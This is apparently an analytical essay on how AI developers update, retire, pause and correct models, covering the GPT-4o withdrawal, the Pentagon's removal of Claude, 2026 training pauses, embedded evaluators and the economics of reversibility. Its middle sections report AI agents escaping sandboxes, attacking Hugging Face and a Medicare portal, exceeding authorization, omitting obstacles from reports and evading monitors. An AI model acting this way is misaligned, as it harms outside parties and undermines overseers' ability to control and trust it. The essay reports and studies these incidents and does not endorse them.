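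Ordinary retraining does little to stop an updated model from failing on cases that the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved every classifier, but the new versions got right only 40 to 76 per cent of the cases that their predecessors had got right. Most real updates involve a smaller jump in data, so these figures may exaggerate the usual disruption. Adding a training penalty for new errors raised these percentages somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but raising them further reduced accuracy more.

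The score is based on the assumption that everyone agrees which answers are right, but people can disagree about sycophantic answers. A developer that counts flattery as an error can remove it without lowering the score, while a user who liked the flattery will see many new failures in the same update.

Much of the recent evidence about updates to language models concerns OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, describes users who had learned GPT-4o's quirks, refined their prompts and built working routines around its answers. Many found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for complicated work. We can't tell from their posts whether GPT-5 was worse at these tasks or just made mistakes they weren't used to.

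Other users called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared the psychological safety of successive GPT models to test such claims, and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. It also reports finding no earlier published measurements of the claimed change. Users may well have noticed a real difference but wrongly described it as coldness.

### Fixed versions and retirement dates

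Developers protect their business customers from this kind of disruption by offering fixed versions. Most companies that build on a model reach it through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. In OpenAI's API, a customer can choose a version with a date in its name, and that version should keep behaving as it did when the customer tested it. The name "chat-latest" instead refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI recommends other models for products that customers depend on.

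Fixed versions do not last indefinitely. OpenAI labels a model "deprecated" once it has announced a retirement date, and the model keeps working until that date. On 2 June 2026, it announced that one group of image models would shut down on 1 December. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a guide for developers, lists a minimum of three months' notice for some specialised models and as little as two weeks for previews. OpenAI can give less notice if safety or legal compliance requires it.

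In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. An older copy of the policy set the minimum at six months and promised that each new model would stay available for at least a year. Anthropic has a practical reason to retire models, because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, so it could in principle bring a retired model back.

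After the retirement date, requests to the old model fail. This can affect people who have never dealt with the developer. Make, a service for linking programs into automatic routines, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any routine calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would stop working after that date. Anthropic offers its customers an audit that shows which of their access keys still call a retiring model. But the audit can't show who reads the model's answers, so it would miss the transfers team in the bank.

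A company that stays on one version of a model avoids updates like the one that made GPT-4o more sycophantic in April 2025, but it also keeps that version's known faults. Suppose a developer releases a new version that repairs a fault and, the same day, gives six months' notice that it will retire the old one. A customer who waits until the deadline will run the faulty version for another six months, usually legally, whereas an airline that ignores an airworthiness directive breaks the law. With 60 days' notice, the fault would disappear sooner, but customers would have less time to find out what the new version will break.

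Developers can avoid some of this trade-off by changing the software around the model instead of the model itself, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5 a new classifier. This helps only with faults that a filter can catch, and a filter that also blocks harmless requests can break a customer's program.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Most users lost access to it at once. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option for paying subscribers.

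In September, OpenAI changed what those subscribers received. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI thus restricted GPT-4o in the conversations where a fault might do the most harm, but kept it available for the rest.

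On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since tried to build that warmth into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, since free users could not choose the model. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, 0.1 per cent could still be several hundred thousand.

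Organisations had longer than other users. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they could use GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. GPT-4o also remained in the API, but not the 2025 version that many users wanted. On 17 February OpenAI removed the API model that tracked ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o. Wu notes that the company had never released a fixed copy of the 2025 version, and that the newest fixed copy dated from November 2024.

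OpenAI did not reverse the second withdrawal, even though Wu found that posting under the hashtag peaked around that time. By then most users had spent six months with the newer models, and OpenAI had adjusted those models in response to the first protest. The number of people who still depended on GPT-4o probably mattered more to the company than how loudly they objected.

### What the protesters wanted

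Lai's study of the first protest examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all of them and found that about 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, while about 13 per cent described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. Only 6 per cent expressed both. Some people wrote that they were grieving for a friend. A creative professional complained that losing the model without notice was "a huge blow to business".

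Lai also examined complaints about losing the choice of model. Of the posts that included such complaints, 27.7 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. Posts with these complaints were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. Of the 31 posts with the most forceful wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", about half used the language of rights. Lai suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model turned private disappointment into a collective protest. That is plausible, but people who already think in terms of rights may also be quicker to write "forced".

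Wu, an independent researcher, followed the hashtag for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts by topic, reason and demand, and a post could be sorted under two reasons. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent.

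Of the posts with a specific demand, 46 per cent asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42 per cent asked it to keep or restore access. These figures are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the sorting of reasons, using one human coder on a sample of 200 posts. Both studies drew their posts from a protest hashtag, so they can't show how many users were indifferent or glad to see the model go.

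There is a good case that these users were defending a legitimate interest. Some had paid for a service that let them choose a model, and had built their work around one that OpenAI removed overnight. OpenAI accepted that they had needed more time. Much of what they asked for, including explanations, reasonable notice and an adequate replacement, would not have required keeping a faulty model in use.

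Critics of the campaign thought users' attachment to GPT-4o was obstructing a safety correction. The model was known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI had listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon, in a post he later deleted. If these critics are right, the restoration kept a known fault in use for about six months because that fault had made people want to keep the model.

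VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the protest was itself evidence of the problem, because the model had shaped its users into resisting its retirement. But people also protest when they lose a tool that was good for them, so the protest alone doesn't show which happened. A post about GPT-4o's comforting presence could come from someone it was helping or from someone it was isolating. To find out, researchers would need to know how users' lives went with GPT-4o and after it, which neither study of the protest measured.

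The two readings also imply different remedies, and OpenAI could have acted on both. In August, it could have announced an end date for the old model and kept it available until then, which would have respected people's work without promising to keep the model. Switching models during sensitive conversations addressed the safety concern more directly, but users resisted that partial correction too. About a fifth of the posts in Wu's collection that made a specific demand opposed changes of this kind to the model's behaviour.

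OpenAI now lets organisations turn on some older models for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Ordinary users still depend on whatever notice the company decides to give them.

### Replacing Claude in the US government

Unlike the protesters, the US Defense Department wanted to get rid of its model, Claude, in 2026. It had the authority to do so but still needed months. The dispute was about contract terms, and nobody had found a fault that required Claude's removal. The case is useful evidence of how hard it is to switch models, because the department had no attachment to Claude and strong reasons to move quickly.

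Federal contractors had used Claude since 2024, and the Department of War signed its first direct contract with Anthropic in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The military had also deployed Claude in classified systems. The department then asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

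On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to label the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. But he also said Anthropic would continue serving the department for up to six months to allow a "seamless transition". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That set a deadline of 2 September.

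The department regarded Anthropic as a security risk and planned to remove its products within six months, but it seems to have needed longer. In late September, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) still described the removal as continuing. About eight months after the designation, MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported a spokesperson's statement that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

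Neither figure measures only the technical work. Hegseth announced the six months in a social media post, and the department has not published what it had to replace or what that cost. Lawsuits may also have slowed the removal. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. But she wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, which let the department keep excluding Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

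There is less evidence from civilian agencies. Mondaq found no government-wide instructions for carrying out the president's order in the weeks after he posted it, and the injunction came within a month. The September ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Some federal agencies were among the first customers to get Mythos 5 back in June, so at least part of the government was still working with the company.

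Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 within hours in June, compared with the department's eight months. Part of the difference is that the public had used Fable 5 for only three days, while Claude had been in government work for about two years. The department was also trying to keep its own work going while it changed supplier, whereas when a developer switches a model off, its customers have to cope immediately, even if they have no replacement.

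The appeals court's majority also thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse military tasks, but Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no hidden access to the models running in national security systems. If she is right, the department was protected from unwelcome changes in much the same way as a company that uses a fixed version. In that case, Anthropic also could not have remotely repaired a dangerous fault in one of those models. It would have had to persuade the department to install the repair.

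## Do AI developers correct their systems when nobody compels them?

Unlike the copies of Claude in classified military systems, most frontier models run on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can pause, change or withdraw them whenever it chooses. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work without a government order. Whether outsiders can count on them to do it again depends partly on what they have promised and how easily they can retract it.

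### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling models that might do serious harm. It describes dangerous abilities, such as carrying out major cyberattacks, and sets a threshold for each in advance. The developer tests its models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, the plan requires certain safeguards to be in place before the developer goes further.

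OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which decides, though a board committee can delay a release. Anthropic has left such decisions to its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Nearly everyone who can stop a release therefore works for the company developing the model.

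Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the strictest promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy matched each level of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pausing development if it did not have them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge, so Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

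Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for easing its safety restrictions, according to Firstpost. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows he will later want to steer towards the Sirens. A pledge to pause has the same purpose, since it matters only when the company would rather carry on.

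Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything, and ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Competition and weak regulation may be good reasons not to make such a pledge, but they don't justify breaking it, since both were foreseeable when Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023.

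The new policy added a requirement for Risk Reports and rules for outside experts to review them, but it has also changed often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 29 months before version 3.0, and then five between February and July 2026. Some of these changes may have been small, but a customer or regulator who relied on the text would have had to reread it almost monthly.

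OpenAI's framework has been similarly loose. Since April 2025 it has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the document in August 2026, this time mainly to add safeguards. A company that can rewrite its own framework at will can weaken it under commercial pressure as easily as it can improve it after an accident.

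### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI stopped or held back its own work at least four times in 2026.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Time before it acted | What it changed | Did work resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a new model, described in July | The model looked for ways around its restrictions | Not published | Added monitoring | Yes |
| Training of models meant for release, for two weeks | The July attack on Hugging Face, and signs that the coming Astra model had critical cyber abilities | About a week from the attack to the first containment measures | Stronger isolation and much wider monitoring | Yes, by 18 August; the largest planned run started on 28 August |
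| Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model reached the internet on 20 September | Apparently none | Blocked internet access and repaired newly found weaknesses | Yes, on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Held before launch | Replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra | A successor came out on 17 November |

The first case involved an unusually persistent model. OpenAI wrote in July that earlier models had generally stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but that this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

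In that month's more serious incident, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke out of their environment and, from 11 to 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

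OpenAI's corrections brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Automated detectors now pass suspicious behaviour to more powerful systems for investigation. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI has therefore decided in advance who should stop a run and when, much as aviation law does for aircraft, but nobody outside the company can enforce the rule.

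During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found some, including routes to the live internet, and OpenAI closed them before it restarted training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

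The exercise also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so most users still lacked the fix months later.

In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found several further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

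OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived nearly two months later. On the second problem, it was worse than the original GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to OpenAI's own safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also better at evading one kind of monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on the shelved version, but the quoted passages do not compare the two.

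Anthropic's Claude models got out of cyber test environments that should have been sealed and into the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

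None of these measures withdrew a product already in public use. OpenAI kept working on its customer products during the August pause, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two training pauses. OpenAI (2026) has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack, but that prototype was never meant for release. The GPT-4o rollback of 2025 is still the best example of a developer quickly and voluntarily correcting a public system, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only after the government's letter. The 2026 record is better evidence that developers will interrupt research and delay a launch than that they will withdraw a popular product.

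### The Medicare portal

A model can harm outsiders before anyone releases it. On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's research models entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the scheme, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

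Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI had logged the incident internally by 12 August. The company therefore took up to 55 days to notice what its model had done and another 29 days to tell the agency.

Gaps in monitoring may explain the first part of the delay. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored frontier training runs and internal deployments, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It logged the Medicare incident while reviewing its models' past activity after the Hugging Face attack, so it might have taken even longer to notice without that attack. Its new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging something suspicious. If it works, it will remove most of this kind of delay.

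Better monitoring would not have shortened the other 29 days. OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out what its model had reached, and its review found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. But Services Australia could not examine its own logs or close the gap until it knew about the incident. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. California's law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report the most serious incidents. It probably didn't cover this one, but the same limit would have brought the notice forward by 14 days.

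ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company with that many awkward disclosures to make has a reason to delay some of them, which is why aviation law requires manufacturers to report faults and doesn't let them choose when.

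### Does a company that pauses alone lose ground?

Anthropic argues against unconditional pledges on the grounds that a company that stops by itself loses customers, staff and influence to less careful competitors, which then set the pace. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators' help.

A simple model shows when this argument applies. Suppose a repair requires a pause of $T$ weeks, each week costs the company $\ell$ in business lost to competitors, and leaving the fault alone would cost it $h$ on average in lawsuits and lost trust. If it considers only its own interests, it will pause when

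$$\ell T < h.$$

With $h = 30$ and $\ell = 5$, the company will accept any pause shorter than six weeks. If the fault would also cause outsiders losses of 100, a pause of up to 26 weeks would be worthwhile overall, but the company still won't accept more than six. If its competitors paused too and $\ell$ fell to 1, it would voluntarily accept up to 30 weeks.

The 2026 pauses fit this pattern. They lasted 11 days, two weeks and several weeks, and the gap between the shelved release and its successor was just under two months. They also weaken the broader claim that competition makes pausing impossible. Anthropic stopped some of its training only months after it dropped its pledge to do so. OpenAI later released a model that it said beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25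 trillion.

This counter-evidence is weaker than it looks. That valuation was below the roughly $1.4 trillion reported in September, and OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until 2027, though the pauses may have been unrelated to either. Anthropic was also pausing some work that summer, so OpenAI was not entirely alone. Customers kept access to both companies' products throughout, so neither company found out what it would lose by withdrawing one.

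The companies were also under outside pressure. Federal regulators were investigating the industry, and in November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The fear of being compelled later probably raised $h$ in the summer and autumn of 2026, but $h$ might fall once public attention moves on.

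### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, examine how it trained its models, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He immediately committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

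Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports these terms and adds that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

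Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish its review. Accenture, a consultancy, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should evaluate it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. Accenture may do competent tests, but it has more to lose than METR from an unwelcome report.

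OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, choosing its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes all four choices but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

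The main dispute is over access to staff. If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

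The difference could matter in a case like the Medicare one. Suppose an employee tells an evaluator in August that a model has entered a government website. Apollo can't publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives the company no veto over findings about incidents, so Anthropic would find it harder to keep a similar delay quiet.

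Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no. METR is small, some of its staff have, by its own account, strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Comparing METR to a bank supervisor is misleading, because a supervisor's power comes from law and the bank can't dismiss it. But METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI that could have kept its monitors from detecting problems, so evaluators can help with detection even without the power to order repairs. They can also check repairs if the company lets them, but they can't authorise a pause.

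### The White House accord and company boards

The voluntary September accord adds more checks of this kind. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight, including scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

In early December the AI accord was still mostly a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The external auditors are due by 31 December, so they may start work a month before the standards exist. Each company will only "aim" to have an oversight committee meet by the end of January. None of these milestones requires a company to pause or withdraw a model if the auditor finds a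 serious fault.

A board can already halt a release, because it can overrule or replace the chief executive. OpenAI's safety committee has a firmer basis than a voluntary framework. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments that the committee could halt a release, even one that the company's framework would allow. OpenAI can't quietly remove that power as it could a clause in its framework. But in its account of the August pause, OpenAI doesn't attribute the pause to a board decision, and a committee that meets occasionally depends on managers to tell it what has gone wrong.

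OpenAI's history also shows how hard it can be for a board to use its power. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

Anthropic tried to protect its board from this sort of pressure with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In mid-November Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public. A listing brings in shareholders who bought at a price based on expectations of rapid growth and would lose money if the directors chosen by the trust ordered a long pause.

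## Does correction become harder the longer one waits?

An owner who waits before correcting an AI system learns more about the fault, but customers meanwhile write more software that depends on the system. Economists can quantify this tradeoff, known as Collingridge's dilemma. The answer depends heavily on whether the owner waits before deployment, when every option is still open, or after it.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

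A government can delay flooding a valley for a reservoir, but it can't restore the valley once it is flooded. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed such choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

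Suppose a benefits agency is about to install an AI system that is worth having on average but has a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault. If the fault exists and the system stays in use, the result will be a net loss of 150. For another 10, the agency can keep the decision reversible, perhaps by maintaining the old system and the staff who know how to run it. If overseers would detect the fault and act on it with probability $d$, reversibility saves on average

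$$0.2 \times 150 \times d = 30d.$$

It costs 10, so it is worth buying only if $d$ is above one third.

The quasi-option value here is $30d$, which is never negative, but the net gain from keeping the choice open is $30d - 10$, which can be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to correct another economist who had confused the two. They also point out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible decisions are always wrong. A chance to learn strengthens the case for waiting, but other considerations may still outweigh it.

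The probability $d$ is the chance that all six steps in the correction chain work. If each step works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, $d$ is only 26 per cent, and reversibility saves about 8, which is less than it costs. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, $d$ is 53 per cent and the saving is about 16. An agency with weak overseers may therefore do better to improve them before paying for a reversible design. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes more generally that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. The Post Office, for instance, was free to stop its prosecutions, but that did the sub-postmasters little good while nobody there was willing to stop them.

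All these numbers are invented, and Croy's objection to Collingridge applies to them. An agency may have no idea whether the chance of a fault is 20 per cent or 2. The value of waiting may also be modest in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Still, to do the calculation, an agency has to ask who would notice a fault and what they would do about it, which it could easily forget to ask when buying a system with an off switch.

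### What delay costs after deployment

The example so far assumes that overseers remove a faulty system at once and at no cost. Suppose instead that the loss of 150 builds up at 15 a year for ten years, and that every year of use adds 5 to the cost of removing the system, because more people and programs have come to depend on it. Removing the system after $t$ years then saves

$$150 - 15t - 5t = 150 - 20t.$$

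If overseers act after two years, removal saves 110, and reversibility is worth its price of 10 only if $d$ is above 0.45. If they take five years, about as long as Robodebt continued after the lawyers' warning, removal saves only 50. The expected saving is then $10d$, so paying 10 for reversibility can't produce a net gain even if detection is certain. After seven and a half years, removal would cost more than the remaining harm, so the agency would have a sensible financial reason to keep a system it knew to be faulty.

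The figure of 5 a year represents entrenchment, which varies widely from one correction to another. It would be close to zero for an instruction like the one that ended income averaging in Australia. Correction can also become easier with time, as it did between OpenAI's two withdrawals of GPT-4o, because OpenAI improved the alternative in the meantime and most users switched to it.

### Should society adopt AI slowly or quickly?

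Economists have applied the same reasoning to whole economies. Two models from 2024 lead to very different advice about how fast to adopt AI.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the harm appears at some random date, and each sector already using the technology has a fixed chance of being unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, regardless of how many sectors have switched, so society learns about the risk simply by waiting.

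In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After $t$ years without one, the chance that it is still coming is

$$\frac{0.2\,e^{-0.05t}}{0.2\,e^{-0.05t} + 0.8},$$

which is 8.4 per cent after 20 years and 3.3 per cent after 40.

A sector should switch once its extra output for the year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. A disaster would leave half the sectors using the technology stuck, so a given sector's chance of getting stuck in the first year is about $0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.5$, or 0.5 per cent. Switching is then worthwhile only if the loss from getting stuck would be less than 200 times the year's extra output. After 40 years without a disaster, the limit is about 1,200 times. The sectors with the least to lose should therefore switch first, and the others should follow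 at an increasing pace. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year.

If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm grows with the technology's power, so a better technology should spread more slowly. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), they hold the harm constant, and faster improvement then speeds up adoption. Their assumption of growing harm is reasonable for cyberattacks or disinformation, which better models make more effective. It seems less suitable for errors such as miscalculated welfare debts, where the harm depends mainly on how many people get a bill.

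Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the harm. They suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

In the main model of *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm without any deployment, as Acemoglu and Lensman in effect assume.

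A small example in Gans's framework shows how much this matters. AI brings a benefit of 100 in each of two periods, but there is a 35 per cent chance that it also does 300 of harm in each. Full use in one period therefore has an expected value of $100 - 105 = -5$. If the AI is harmful, full use in the first period is certain to reveal it, half use has an even chance of doing so, and no use reveals nothing. In the laboratory version, researchers have an even chance of finding the harm however much society uses the AI. In the second period, society uses AI fully if that now looks worthwhile and otherwise keeps use as low as it can. The table gives the expected total over both periods.

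| Use in the first period | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60 | −10 | 25 | −10 |
| Half | 27.5 | 10 | 27.5 | 10 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If people learn about the AI by using it and can reverse their decision, they should adopt it fully at once. They expect to lose 5 in the first period, but there is a 65 per cent chance that the AI is safe, in which case they gain 100 in the second. If it isn't safe, they can withdraw it. If they can't reverse the decision, limited use is better than either full adoption or waiting, because they learn something without committing everyone to the AI. If they can learn in a laboratory instead, they should wait, whether or not they can reverse the decision.

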